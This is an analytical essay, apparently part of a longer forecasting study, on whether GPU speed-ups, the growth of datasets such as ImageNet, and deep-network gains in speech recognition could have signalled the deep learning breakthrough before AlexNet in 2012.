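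Cireşan and colleagues called these early gains "relatively modest". Programmers had to express their calculations as graphics operations until 2007, when Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, its system for writing general programs for its cards in a language similar to C.

The speed-ups then grew quickly. The 2010 paper by Cireşan's group reports a factor of 40 for a fully connected network that reads handwritten digits. A year later the group moved on to convolutional networks, and *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes how they divided the work. In the forward pass, each unit gets its own thread, a small stream of instructions, and neighbouring threads can share filter weights. The backward pass is harder because each error in one layer affects many units in the layer before, and threads that add corrections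 to the same number have to wait for one another. The group therefore had each unit in the earlier layer collect its own corrections, so that no two threads write to the same place.

| Work | Hardware | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | PC graphics card | 3 GHz Pentium 4 | Over 3 times |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | GTX 280 | Core 2 Quad 9450 | 40 times |
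| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011, small networks | GTX 480 or 580 | Core i7-920 | Just over 10 times |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011, largest networks | GTX 480 or 580 | Core i7-920 | Over 60 times |

Other groups had similar results. *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks*, from 2010, reports speedups of 2 to 24 times, with larger gains for larger networks. In 2009, Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford used GPUs to train a deep belief network, a type of model that Hinton's group had introduced in 2006. It had 100 million parameters, compared with 60 million in AlexNet.

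### Were the comparisons fair?

Comparing a well-written GPU program with a badly written CPU program can exaggerate the GPU's speed advantage. In an example on a University of Alaska Fairbanks lecture page, a graphics card computed a network's S-shaped function 200 times faster than a CPU. According to the page, the comparison favored the card because the CPU was an old Pentium 4, the compiler was poor, and the card had a built-in circuit for a step that the CPU had to carry out in software.

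Cireşan's figure of 40 deserves some of the same suspicion. The group acknowledges that special CPU instructions could have made training at most four times faster. Perfect use of the processor's four cores would have given another factor of four. If the CPU program did neither, the GPU's true advantage could in principle have been as small as 2.5. In practice it would have been much larger, because the 60,000 training images did not fit into the processor's fast memory and the cores would have spent much of their time waiting for data.

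The 2011 comparison is better because the group had the compiler optimise the CPU version. But compilers of the time usually could not spread such a program over several cores, so the factor of 60 probably comes from comparing a whole graphics card with one of the CPU's four cores. Perfect use of all four would reduce the factor to 15.

*Motorcycle Classification in Urban Scenarios using Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2018) cites a later benchmark that points to a gain of about the same size. The benchmark used Caffe, a popular neural network package, with Nvidia's optimised software to train a standard ImageNet network. A Tesla K40 GPU was a little more than ten times as fast as an Intel CPU of the same period.

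A sensible estimate is therefore that a graphics card runs a large network about ten times as fast as a CPU when programmers have carefully optimized the code for both. Understanding AI puts the advantage of AlexNet's two cards at "hundreds of times", which looks too high. Even if each card had been 60 times as fast as the CPU, the two together would have been 120 times as fast.

A tenfold gain was still large. CPU price-performance had taken 7.7 years on average to improve that much, so a group that switched to GPUs moved nearly eight years ahead of the trend. Most researchers did not have a perfectly tuned CPU program, so the larger factors were more accurate for them.

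Designing a network was mostly trial and error, and GPUs made many more trials possible. In the 2011 experiments, the largest network took 35 minutes on a GPU to make one pass through NORB, a set of photographs of toys, and more than 35 hours on the CPU. The group trained that network 100 times from different random starting weights to see how much the results varied. At about five passes per run, 100 runs would take 12 days on one GPU and two years on the CPU, too long for anyone to attempt.

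### AlexNet on a workstation from 1995

The level that computing had reached by 2011 is easiest to see by running AlexNet's training backwards in time. The calculation needs four figures:

- The training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, or 10 to 12 days of work for a single card.
- A card of that kind was 10 to 60 times as fast as a Core i7-920. On that processor the job would have taken between 100 and 720 days.
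- Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processor cores in the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower than in 2010. That makes 5 to 39 years.
- Going back another three years, to 1995, costs a further factor of 3.7 at Nordhaus's rate of one doubling every 1.6 years.

The result is somewhere between 20 and 145 years. The range is wide because the GPU's advantage is uncertain, and the factor of 20 is only a rough minimum. The calculation also ignores memory, which would have been another serious problem. But no reasonable choice of figures makes the job short enough for a research project. Starting it wouldn't have made sense either, because computers were improving so quickly that someone who waited ten years and bought a new machine would have finished first.

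The 2010 digit-reading network is firmer evidence for the same result, because the group measured GPU and CPU speeds on one computer. The network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train on the GPU. The CPU ran at a fortieth of that speed and would have needed about six months. A processor from the late 1990s would have needed ten years.

Researchers in the 1990s lacked the computing power to build AlexNet, however persistent they were. But cheaper computing power was less useful as a signal of the breakthrough, because nobody in 2011 knew how much was enough, and the record up to then suggested that a network's size alone was not enough. Raina's group had trained a network larger than AlexNet in 2009, and vision researchers had kept using their existing methods.

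### The acceleration was hard to see

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the total number of operations used to train each of 123 milestone systems. From the 1950s to about 2010, the total per system doubled roughly every 20 months, about the pace of Moore's law. After that, it doubled roughly every six months.

Doubling every six months gives a thousandfold increase in five years, compared with eightfold when doubling takes 20 months. The change of pace was therefore enormous, but it was nearly invisible at the cut-off date. A trend line fitted to the systems published up to 2009 has a doubling time of 21.3 months. Adding the systems from 2010 and 2011 shortens it only to 19.6 months, and the confidence intervals (16 to 31 months and 16 to 25 months, respectively) overlap almost completely.

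That comparison slightly understates the signal, because two more years of data can hardly change the slope of a line that starts in 1952. The end of the line moved more, from about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations in the fit up to 2009 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ in the fit up to 2011. That is a 15-fold increase, while two more years of the old trend would have brought a little over a twofold increase. Some of the systems of 2010 and 2011 must have used far more computing than the trend predicted.

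A forecaster might have missed the difference, because only seven systems separate the two fits and their sizes vary widely. The list also depends on hindsight. Sevilla and colleagues picked systems partly for having more than 1,000 citations or for their historical importance, and a paper from 2010 had neither by the end of 2011. Someone drawing up the list at the time would have had to guess which of hundreds of recent papers belonged on it.

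Sevilla's group dates the start of the deep learning era to 2010 rather than 2012, partly because training large models on GPUs was already common by then. That date seems right historically, but the group chose it using data from the following decade.

### Neural chips in the 1990s

The earlier false dawns also had special hardware. Between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, several companies sold chips designed for neural networks. Intel made ETANN (Electronically Trainable Analog Neural Network) and later the digital Ni1000, while a smaller company, Adaptive Solutions, made CNAPS. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, helped pay for all of this work and guided it as part of an eight-year neural network programme that began in 1988.

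The engineering was sound. An analogue chip represents numbers as voltages or currents. Joining two wires adds their currents, so the chip can compute a weighted sum without the steps a digital processor needs. Low-precision digital chips keep only a few digits of each number, which lets them fit more multipliers into the same area. Both ideas have since come back, and the low-precision arithmetic in today's AI chips comes directly from the second.

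Progress in ordinary processors made the chips obsolete. Alspector and Dietterich write that "relentless progress in digital technology" superseded them. Alspector had worked on such chips himself. Dan Hammerstrom, who founded Adaptive Solutions and contributes a short piece to the same article, also gives Moore's law much of the credit for later progress. Both men had reason to favor their own hardware, so their agreement is some evidence that ordinary processors mattered more.

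If a special chip was ten times as fast as the best processor for the same money, and processors doubled in speed every 1.6 years, they would catch up in 5.3 years. The company making the chip needed some of that time to finish it, and customers needed more to write software for it. The company then had to design a successor good enough to regain the lead, and pay for it out of sales to a few hundred laboratories. Hammerstrom adds that Moore's law in some ways discouraged new chip designs, because designers could double performance for the price by moving to a new manufacturing process.

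GPUs avoided this problem because gamers paid for them. Nvidia released faster cards every year or two whether or not anyone trained networks on them, and over the long run their price-performance improved roughly as fast as that of CPUs. A tenfold advantage over CPUs in 2010 was therefore likely to last.

A forecaster could have seen the difference without hindsight, because the argument for why graphics cards might succeed where neural chips had failed was in print seven years before AlexNet. Steinkraus and colleagues open their 2005 paper by observing that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". They then present the graphics card, already in every PC, as a way to avoid these problems. The speed-up was only threefold at that point, and poor software remained a problem for another two years.

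### Evidence on the other side

Few people outside a handful of laboratories acted on that argument. Nvidia announced CUDA in late 2006, and Wall Street was dismayed, according to a *New Yorker* article that Understanding AI quotes. The company was spending billions on what one observer called "an obscure corner of academic and scientific computing". By the end of 2008 its share price had fallen 70%. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

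The share price means little, since 2008 was a terrible year for shares in general. The downloads are harder to dismiss. Anyone tracking the adoption of GPU computing, as the National Research Council's committee recommended for new technologies, would have seen that interest had already peaked. But the downloads covered everything scientists did on GPUs, such as simulating the weather, as well as neural networks. Perhaps a few hundred people training networks were becoming more enthusiastic while thousands of others lost interest, which total downloads could not have shown.

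In 2009, after his group had used CUDA to train a network for speech, Hinton "told a thousand machine-learning researchers they should go and buy Nvidia cards". He wrote to Nvidia to say so and asked for a free card. The company refused, so even the maker of the hardware did not think this use was worth giving one card away.

A deeper problem is that the established methods could use GPUs too. In 2008, Bryan Catanzaro and two colleagues presented a way to train support vector machines on GPUs at a leading machine learning conference. Sevilla and colleagues list it among the GPU work that came before AlexNet. A forecaster therefore could not have told from cheap computing alone whether neural networks or the established methods would win.

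Cheaper computing power would favour neural networks only if they made better use of it than other methods did. There was some reason to expect this, because a network could use the extra computing to learn better features, while systems like Oxford's relied on features that people had designed. But the hardware signal also depends on whether larger networks did keep improving.

### The hardware lottery

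The computer scientist Sara Hooker has made the most general argument that hardware decided the outcome. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) summarises her argument that an idea in computing succeeds partly because it suits the hardware and software of its day, not only because it is good. Hooker calls this the hardware lottery. On this account, decades without progress in deep networks were "due in large part to incompatible hardware". CPUs could not do enough of the work in parallel, and moving numbers in and out of memory took too long. Then the games industry spent billions of dollars developing a chip that happened to suit neural networks.

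Cireşan's 2010 experiment came close to directly testing whether computing power made the difference. Most researchers believed that backpropagation failed in networks with many layers unless pretraining came first. Cireşan's group asked whether such networks didn't work or just needed more training time. They trained networks on a graphics card using plain backpropagation, which they called "the ancient algorithm", without pretraining. Their best network had five hidden layers and a lower error on the standard test of handwritten digits than any earlier method. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

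Besides using new hardware, the group distorted the training images afresh on every pass. That technique dated from 2003, but it was practical here only because the card was fast enough. So by March 2010 there was published evidence that computing power was what had been missing and that pretraining was optional. This is the best hardware evidence from before the cut-off date. Its weakness is that reading digits was a nearly solved problem, on which several other methods had error rates almost as low.

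Leech and colleagues call the hardware lottery "obviously an incomplete explanation", and AlexNet supports their view. Replacing the S-shaped function with max(0, x) made training six times faster in the Toronto team's test. That change would have worked on any computer, and its speedup was more than half of what a GPU provided when measured fairly. Leech and colleagues also point to mistaken beliefs that held researchers back. Many thought that large networks were bound to memorise their training data, or that training would get stuck at a poor solution. Faster chips did not refute those beliefs on their own, but they made it easier to test them.

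The larger difficulty for a forecaster is that people usually identify the winner of a lottery only after the draw. Intel designed ETANN specifically for neural networks, so a believer in the argument could have taken the chip in 1991 as a sign that they had won the lottery. Compatible hardware also needs a mass market that keeps it improving, which GPUs had and the neural chips lacked. Steinkraus's group had given the reasons for this condition in 2005, so it was not simply added in hindsight to fit what happened in 2012.

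### Was the signal present?

The definition depends on whether the computing that a dollar bought *for training networks* grew faster over the previous five years than its long-run trend. Judged only by the price of GPU operations, 2011 does not meet it, because operations per dollar had grown about fourfold, against 4.5-fold for the long-run CPU trend. But researchers could not use most of those operations for training in 2006, when a graphics card was perhaps three times as fast as a CPU. By 2011 a card was about ten times as fast as a CPU, and CPUs themselves gave some 4.5 times as much computing for the money. If the relative prices of the two kinds of chip stayed about the same, a dollar bought around 15 times as much training as it had five years earlier, which is well above the trend even with the cautious figure of ten.

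| Measure | End of 1991 | End of 1996 | End of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips became cheaper faster than the long-run trend | Unclear | Unclear, perhaps present | Absent |
| A new kind of hardware made training much cheaper | Unclear | Probably absent | Present |
| **Signal as defined** | **Unclear** | **Unclear** | **Present** |

The 1991 case is unclear because the first neural chips were on sale, but it is uncertain how much training they delivered per dollar. By 1996 ordinary processors were catching up with such chips or had overtaken them, and were improving unusually fast, possibly fast enough to meet the definition.

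Given the speed of ordinary processors in the 1990s, it is safer to assume that one of the false dawns also had this signal. Laplace's rule then gives the signal a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which would raise a forecaster's probability of a breakthrough from 10% to 13%.

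## Did larger datasets point to neural networks?

Large neural networks need many training examples as well as fast hardware. AlexNet risked memorising even its 1.2 million training images, and nobody in the 1990s had a collection of labelled photographs nearly that large. Such collections grew more than two hundredfold between 2006 and 2011. This growth did not clearly favour neural networks over other methods, because anyone could download the new data, and support vector machines won the first two contests that used it.

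### How fast the collections grew

The sizes of the photograph collections below come from *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the dataset of that name, and *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a talk by two of the dataset's makers. The handwriting figures come from *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Bastien, Bengio and colleagues, 2010). NIST is the US standards institute.

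| Year | Collection | Images | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | NIST Special Database 19 (handwritten digits and letters) | 814,255 | 62 |
| 1998 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 for training | 10 |
| 2003 | Caltech-101 | About 9,000 | 101 |
| 2005 | LabelMe | 30,000 to 37,000 | About 200 |
| 2006 | ESP game, public part | 60,000 | No fixed list |
| 2006–2012 | PASCAL VOC | About 30,000 | 20 |
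| 2008 | Tiny Images | 80 million, unchecked | About 80,000 |
| 2009 | ImageNet, when first published | 3.2 million | 5,247 |
| 2010 | ImageNet contest, training set | 1.2 million | 1,000 |
| 2011 | ImageNet | 14 to 15 million | Nearly 22,000 |

At the end of 2006, the largest public set of labelled photographs was probably the one from the ESP game, in which two players typed words for the same picture and scored when their words matched. It had 60,000 images. Five years later the largest set had 14 million, about 230 times as many, which means the size roughly tripled every year. If handwriting counts too, the starting figure is NIST's 814,255 images and the growth is only 17-fold, which still passes the tenfold test.

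The result doesn't depend on ImageNet alone. Tiny Images contains whatever image search engines returned for every noun in a dictionary-like database, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Deng and colleagues thought that between 10% and 25% of those pictures matched the noun searched for, which would still be 8 to 20 million images.

Researchers could see datasets growing at the time. In 2009 Deng's group estimated that ImageNet was 100 times the size of the small datasets most vision researchers used to test their programs. Lecture slides from the University of Washington in autumn 2011 listed the new datasets as steps towards one to ten million examples.

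The 1990s revival may also pass the test. NIST's database had two-thirds as many labelled images in 1995 as AlexNet's training set had in 2012. NIST's images were small pictures of single characters, far less varied than photographs, but only the number of examples matters under the definition. The revival passes if the largest public set at the end of 1991 had fewer than about 81,000 labelled images, but the size of that set is uncertain.

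Transcribed speech is the other data that matters here, because speech was the field where neural networks competed most seriously in the 1990s.

| Released | Collection | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | TIMIT (read sentences) | About 5 |
| 1992–93 | Switchboard (telephone conversations) | About 300 |
| 1997–98 | Broadcast News | 200, of which 142 are speech |
| 2004–05 | Fisher (telephone conversations) | About 2,000 |

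The Broadcast News figures are from *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000). Switchboard is about 60 times the size of TIMIT, and that growth came between the end of 1991 and the end of 1996. Some other 1991 datasets were larger than TIMIT, but the growth was still at least tenfold unless one of them had more than 30 hours of speech. Between 2006 and 2011, by contrast, Fisher remained about the largest public collection of English speech. In speech, then, the signal was probably present during a false dawn and absent before the breakthrough.

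### How ImageNet's makers got their labels

Fei-Fei Li had collected Caltech-101 as a student by searching the web and checking the pictures herself over a few months. At Princeton she wanted to cover every kind of object that people commonly encounter. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that there were about 30,000.

Her group took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. A husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. The group searched for each set's synonyms on several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the group ran more queries by adding a word from higher up the hierarchy ("whippet dog") and translating the names into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate images per category on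 average. Only about one in ten search results showed the right object, so people had to remove the rest.

The group originally planned to hire Princeton undergraduates to label the images. Li and Deng reproduce the calculation that ended this plan. For each of 40,000 categories, three people would have to check each of 10,000 candidate images. At two images a second, that would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years of nonstop work. One person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed more than 80 years. The group considered letting a program do part of the sorting, but decided that labels made with a program's help could only be as good as the best programs of the day.

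Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, solved the problem. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked pictures for ImageNet. If the original estimate of the total work was right, they averaged less than three and a half hours each. According to Understanding AI, the whole job took about two years.

Workers made mistakes and disagreed, particularly about fine distinctions, so the group had several people vote on each picture. At least ten people looked at each picture in a sample from every category, which showed how reliable different vote counts were. Two yes votes and no objections made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat. For the remaining pictures, the group collected votes until the probability was high enough. When other people later checked 80 categories, 99.7% of the images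 were correctly labeled.

The growth was therefore a break from the existing trend. Before ImageNet, the size of a carefully labelled collection depended on how long a few researchers, students or volunteers were willing to keep working. The photograph sets of 2003 to 2006 all held between 9,000 and 60,000 images, and extrapolating from them would have given a poor forecast for 2011. ImageNet used search engines to find pictures and a paid crowd to check them, so money became the limit. That change was public by June 2009, when the ImageNet paper described the method and announced a goal of about 50 million images within two years. The group collected fewer than a third of that, but the result was still more than 200 times larger than any public set of labelled photographs from 2006.

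However, nothing in the method favoured neural networks. To show the dataset's uses, Deng and colleagues ran recognition experiments that compared each new picture with its closest matches in ImageNet. One version used SIFT, the hand-designed image summary that Oxford's team also used in 2012. In their 2017 talk, Li and Deng list the return of neural networks among ImageNet's "unexpected outcomes".

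### What people expected from more data

A few months into the ImageNet project, in 2007, a mentor told Li, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." Li said in a later interview that before ImageNet people "did not believe in data". Both quotes are later recollections, so they are weak evidence. But the leading computer vision conference gave the ImageNet paper only a poster in 2009, and there is better evidence from the time of what researchers thought data could do.

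The best experiment came from language processing. In 2001 two Microsoft researchers, Banko and Brill, complained in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* that the collections used to train language programs had hardly grown since 1995, although the web was full of text. They picked a task that needed no hand labeling. A program had to choose whether "to", "too" or "two" was missing from a sentence, and any well-edited text already contains the answer. Earlier work had trained on less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion, trained five standard learning methods on growing portions of the text, and tested them on ten such sets of easily confused words.

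Accuracy rose by roughly equal steps for all five methods each time the data grew tenfold, and it had not clearly levelled off even at a billion words, though one method could not handle more than 100 million. The worst method trained on 20 million words beat the best method trained on one million. A curve that stopped at a million words had seemed to be flattening out, so anyone relying on it would have given up far too early.

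The ranking of the methods changed too. A very simple program that counted neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. This matters more here than the general improvement, because it means the best method on small data may not be the best on large data. One of the five methods was a perceptron, a neural network with a single layer of weights, but readers could not tell how it had done because Banko and Brill, who did not want the study to become a comparison of methods, left most of their curves unlabelled.

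Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the mistakes that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the useful clue was rare, so more text might have helped. In 42%, the features that people had chosen for the program did not contain the answer, so no amount of text would have helped. This is a decent argument for methods that learn their own features, although they did not suggest neural networks.

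Most tasks had no free labels. Banko and Brill estimated that marking a billion words with their parts of speech by hand would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million.

By 2009 prominent researchers were arguing for more data, but not for the kind of deep neural network that succeeded with AlexNet in 2012. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, argued that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models". One of their examples was a program that replaces an unwanted object in a photograph with a piece of another photograph. It did badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and well with millions. They recommended counting short sequences of words, or using linear classifiers with millions of specific features, and memorising where possible. They advised against waiting for hand-labelled data and warned that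 abstract representations without counterparts in language are hard to learn and tend to lose information.

AlexNet used hand-labelled data to learn abstract representations. Someone who took the Google article seriously in 2009 would have been right about the importance of data but would probably have chosen the wrong method. The article does not mention neural networks. Within days a blog post, also called *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), welcomed it as support for the writer's own field, non-parametric Bayesian statistics.

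Vision researchers had more specific doubts by 2011. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a program to guess which of 12 well-known datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for random guessing, so each dataset evidently had a recognisable style. Caltech's car pictures were mostly side views, while ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

Torralba and Efros trained programs to recognise cars using one collection and tested them on others. The programs' average precision, a score with a maximum of 100, fell from 53.4 on pictures from the same collection to 27.5 on the rest. Programs trained on ImageNet handled other collections better than those trained on most of the older sets, but their score still dropped by 40%. Torralba and Efros found no sign that adding data would stop helping, but they described an "annoying logarithmic dependency"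 in which each further gain of the same size needed ten times the data. They estimated that a modest improvement to a car detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 50,000 examples from LabelMe. They judged the existing collections "better than nothing, but not by much" for use in the real world.

All of their tests used support vector machines, so the slow gains could have been a limit of the method. In 2011 that was one of several possible explanations, and Torralba and Efros had an example that suggested data mattered more than method. A neural network had produced the first breakthrough in face detection in the 1990s, but they credited mainly the training pictures, because very different methods had done about as well once trained on similar data.

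### Which method would gain most?

More data helps a forecaster choose between methods only if one of them makes better use of it. Researchers at Bell Labs had worked out how to measure this by 1993. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, modelled the test error of a method trained on n examples as

test error = a + b / n^α

where a is the error that remains however much data the method gets, b sets how much extra error it makes on small data, and α sets how quickly that extra error shrinks. Error on the training examples starts low and rises towards the same floor, roughly as a − b / n^α. Adding the two errors therefore gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b / n^α, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A few short training runs are enough to estimate all three numbers and predict the result of a long one.

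A method that does better than another on a small dataset can easily do worse on a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with hand-designed features has an error of 20% + 20%/√n and a neural network has an error of 5% + 60%/√n, where n is the number of examples in thousands. With 1,000 examples, the hand-designed system's error is 40% and the network's is 65%. With 16,000, the hand-designed system's error is 25% and the network's is 20%. The curves cross at about 7,000 examples, so tests on smaller collections would favor the hand-designed system even though the network does better with more data.

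Cortes and colleagues tried the method on two versions of LeCun's digit-reading network, one with extra filters. Short runs suggested that the larger version would make fewer than half as many errors once both had trained on 60,000 NIST digits. The full run took three weeks and confirmed the prediction. The forecast was impressive, but it only compared neural networks with each other. The result also shows that neural networks made good use of more data in the middle of a false dawn. Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, two of the five researchers, published the modern form of the support vector machine two years later.

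Speech recognition results from slightly after the 1996 cut-off date show that a method can improve steadily with data and still lose, because its rivals are improving too. Some researchers had worried that neural networks could not exploit large speech collections, so Robinson and colleagues trained networks on 9.25, 18.5, 37 and 74 hours of broadcast news. The error rate kept falling as they increased the data and network size together. Ellis and Morgan (1999) found the same on this task in *Size matters*, though with diminishing returns for the largest systems. But in the official 1998 evaluation, the complete system from Robinson's group still had a word error rate about 30% higher than the best competitors, which used older statistical models. The group blamed much of the gap on their system's inability to adapt to individual speakers, which the older models did easily.

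Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal ran the closest thing to the right experiment before 2012. In 2010 Bastien and colleagues compared pretrained deep networks with shallow ones with a single hidden layer, on the 62 digits and letters of NIST's database. They trained both kinds on about 650,000 real characters, and also on sets of 82 million examples made by slanting, stretching and otherwise distorting characters from NIST and other sources. The deep networks gained more from the additional examples than the shallow ones. The deep networks also matched human accuracy on the ordinary test characters, where people recruited through Mechanical Turk were wrong 18.2% of the time. A shorter version appeared the next year as *Deep Learners Benefit More from Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Bengio, Bastien and colleagues, 2011).

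Support vector machines were hardly tested on the larger datasets. The computation needed to train them grew with the square of the number of examples, while the computation for each pass of a network through the data grows in proportion to that number. Going from 60,000 examples to 82 million would multiply the computation by almost two million for a support vector machine and by about 1,400 for each pass of a network. Bastien's group trained support vector machines on as much data as would fit in memory and found that they did substantially worse than even the shallow networks.

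This was real evidence, available before the cut-off date, that growing datasets would favour deep networks, but it had two gaps. First, the squared growth in computation applied to support vector machines with curved boundaries. Vision teams like Oxford's had already avoided it by using flat boundaries, which take much less computation to train, and they handled the full contest dataset without trouble. Second, the test used single characters, where neural networks had done well since the 1980s, and most of the additional examples were artificial, so nobody could be sure the result would hold for photographs.

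Another hint came from language modeling in 2011, when Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues trained neural networks on large text collections to predict the next word. The networks cut a broadcast news transcriber's word error rate by around 10% compared with a large model that counted four-word sequences. Counting sequences was the approach the Google researchers had recommended for large datasets. But a comparison at one data size doesn't show whether the gap widened as the data grew.

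A forecaster needed to see how well a convolutional network and a support vector machine each performed when trained on 10,000, 100,000 and a million photographs from ImageNet. None of these studies included that comparison, although the data and graphics cards for it had been available since 2010.

### Was the signal present?

| Measure | End of 1991 | End of 1996 | End of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
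| Largest public set of labelled images grew tenfold in five years | Unclear | Unclear | Present |
| Largest public set of transcribed speech grew tenfold in five years | Unclear | Probably present | Absent |
| **Signal as defined, with vision as the field** | **Unclear** | **Unclear** | **Present** |

The 1990s revival may also have had larger datasets, given NIST's handwriting database and the growth of speech data. If one false dawn had this signal, its likelihood ratio is 1.3, the same as for cheaper computing.

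Defining the signal as "at least a million labelled photographs" would raise the ratio to 2.7, because that was true in 2011 and false at both earlier dates. But before AlexNet there was no particular reason to choose a million rather than a hundred thousand or a hundred million.

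## Were wins in speech and other fields a better signal than those of the 1990s?

Any method could use cheaper chips and larger datasets, so a forecaster could not tell from either which method would win. Results in other fields were better evidence. If neural networks had started to beat well-tuned rivals at one hard perceptual task by the end of 2011, they might do the same at another. Speech recognition offers the best comparison with the 1990s, because researchers tested neural networks there both then and in the years before 2012, in nearly the same role and against the same rival method.

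### How a speech recogniser worked

A speech recogniser of the 1990s or 2000s cut a recording into overlapping slices, or frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. It turned each frame into a few dozen numbers describing the sound's energy at low and high frequencies and how that energy was changing.

A hidden Markov model then handled order and timing by treating speech as movement along a chain of states. English has roughly 60 phones, or basic sounds, and each usually has three states, for its beginning, middle and end. A pronunciation dictionary joins phones into words. At every frame the model either stays in the current state or moves to the next, with probabilities learned from recordings. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser has only the sound and must work out which states produced it.

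The recogniser also needs a score for how well each frame fits each state, and the standard tool for this was a Gaussian mixture. This is a set of bell curves, in a space with one dimension for each number in the frame, which training places over the frames that belong to the state. Finally, the recogniser searches for the sentence with the highest value of

p(sound | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor comes from the states and their scores, and the second from a language model, which estimates how likely those words are in that order.

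The "t" in "tree" sounds different from the "t" in "tea", so good systems had separate states for each triphone, which is a phone with a particular pair of neighbours. Sixty phones make 216,000 triphones, far too many to learn separately, so researchers merged similar states until a few hundred or a few thousand remained.

A neural network can take over the scoring and leave everything else alone. It takes in one frame with several neighbours on each side and gives a probability for each state. The hidden Markov model needs the opposite, the probability of the sound given the state, but Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

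p(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × p(sound) / P(state)

Since p(sound) is the same for every state, the recogniser can leave it out and divide the network's output by how common the state is in the training data. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 30% and the middle of an "f" 3%. If silence makes up 30% of the training frames and the middle of an "f" 0.3%, their scores are 1 and 10, so the "f" fits the sound better.

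Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain why this might help in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. Neighbouring frames are strongly correlated. Gaussian mixtures in their usual simplified form handle correlated inputs badly, so they gain little from extra frames, while a neural network can use them without this problem.

### From a small gain to a large one

The new results began with a small test on TIMIT, the five-hour collection of read sentences. Researchers score it by phone error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added phones. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton fine-tuned pretrained networks on 462 speakers and tested them on 24 others. Their best network had an error rate of 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method.

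They presented this in December 2009 at a workshop that Hinton organised with Li Deng and Dong Yu of Microsoft. The NeurIPS announcement, *Deep Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications*, reports "virtually no effective communication" between machine learning and speech researchers, even though both groups were interested in deep models.

Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) recall in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that the result was only slightly better than that of the best rival system, a quite different kind of model. Microsoft's researchers became more interested when they found that the two systems made very different mistakes. At about the same time, another group achieved a similar improvement on TIMIT with Gaussian mixtures, simply by borrowing techniques from larger recognisers. Gains on TIMIT also often failed to carry over to harder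 tasks, as Hinton and colleagues acknowledge, so a sceptic at the end of 2009 had no reason to change their mind.

George Dahl, one of Hinton's students, ran the next, harder test as an intern at Microsoft, using recordings of people searching for businesses by voice on their phones, with music, accents and background chatter. The results are in Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012), *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, which the journal put online in April 2011. With 24 hours of training speech and a vocabulary of 65,000 words, a Gaussian system got 63.8% of queries entirely right and a network with five hidden layers got 69.6%, which reduced the share of queries with errors by 16%. Training took about four days on a GPU and would have taken three months without one.

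Microsoft's baseline was respectable. Its simplest Gaussian system scored 60.4% with 24 hours of training speech, and better training raised that to 63.8%. Another team had reached 62.9% with 130 hours of transcribed speech and about 2,000 hours of less reliable data.

The largest improvement came from training the network to predict triphone states instead of states of plain phones. On development data, this raised the score of a network with one hidden layer from 59.3% to 68.1%, enough to beat the best Gaussian system, which scored 65.5%. Pretraining made little difference with only one hidden layer. Adding more layers raised the score by about another two points.

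In August 2011 Microsoft reported a much larger gain on Switchboard, a public set of telephone conversations that speech laboratories had used for years. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, trained a deep neural network on 309 hours of speech and cut the word error rate by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The error rate fell by 22% to 28% on four other tasks that matched the training data less well.

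The network also matched Microsoft's best previous system, which had an error rate of 18.6%. Unlike the network, that system used roughly 2,000 hours of speech, adapted itself to each speaker and went over each recording several times.

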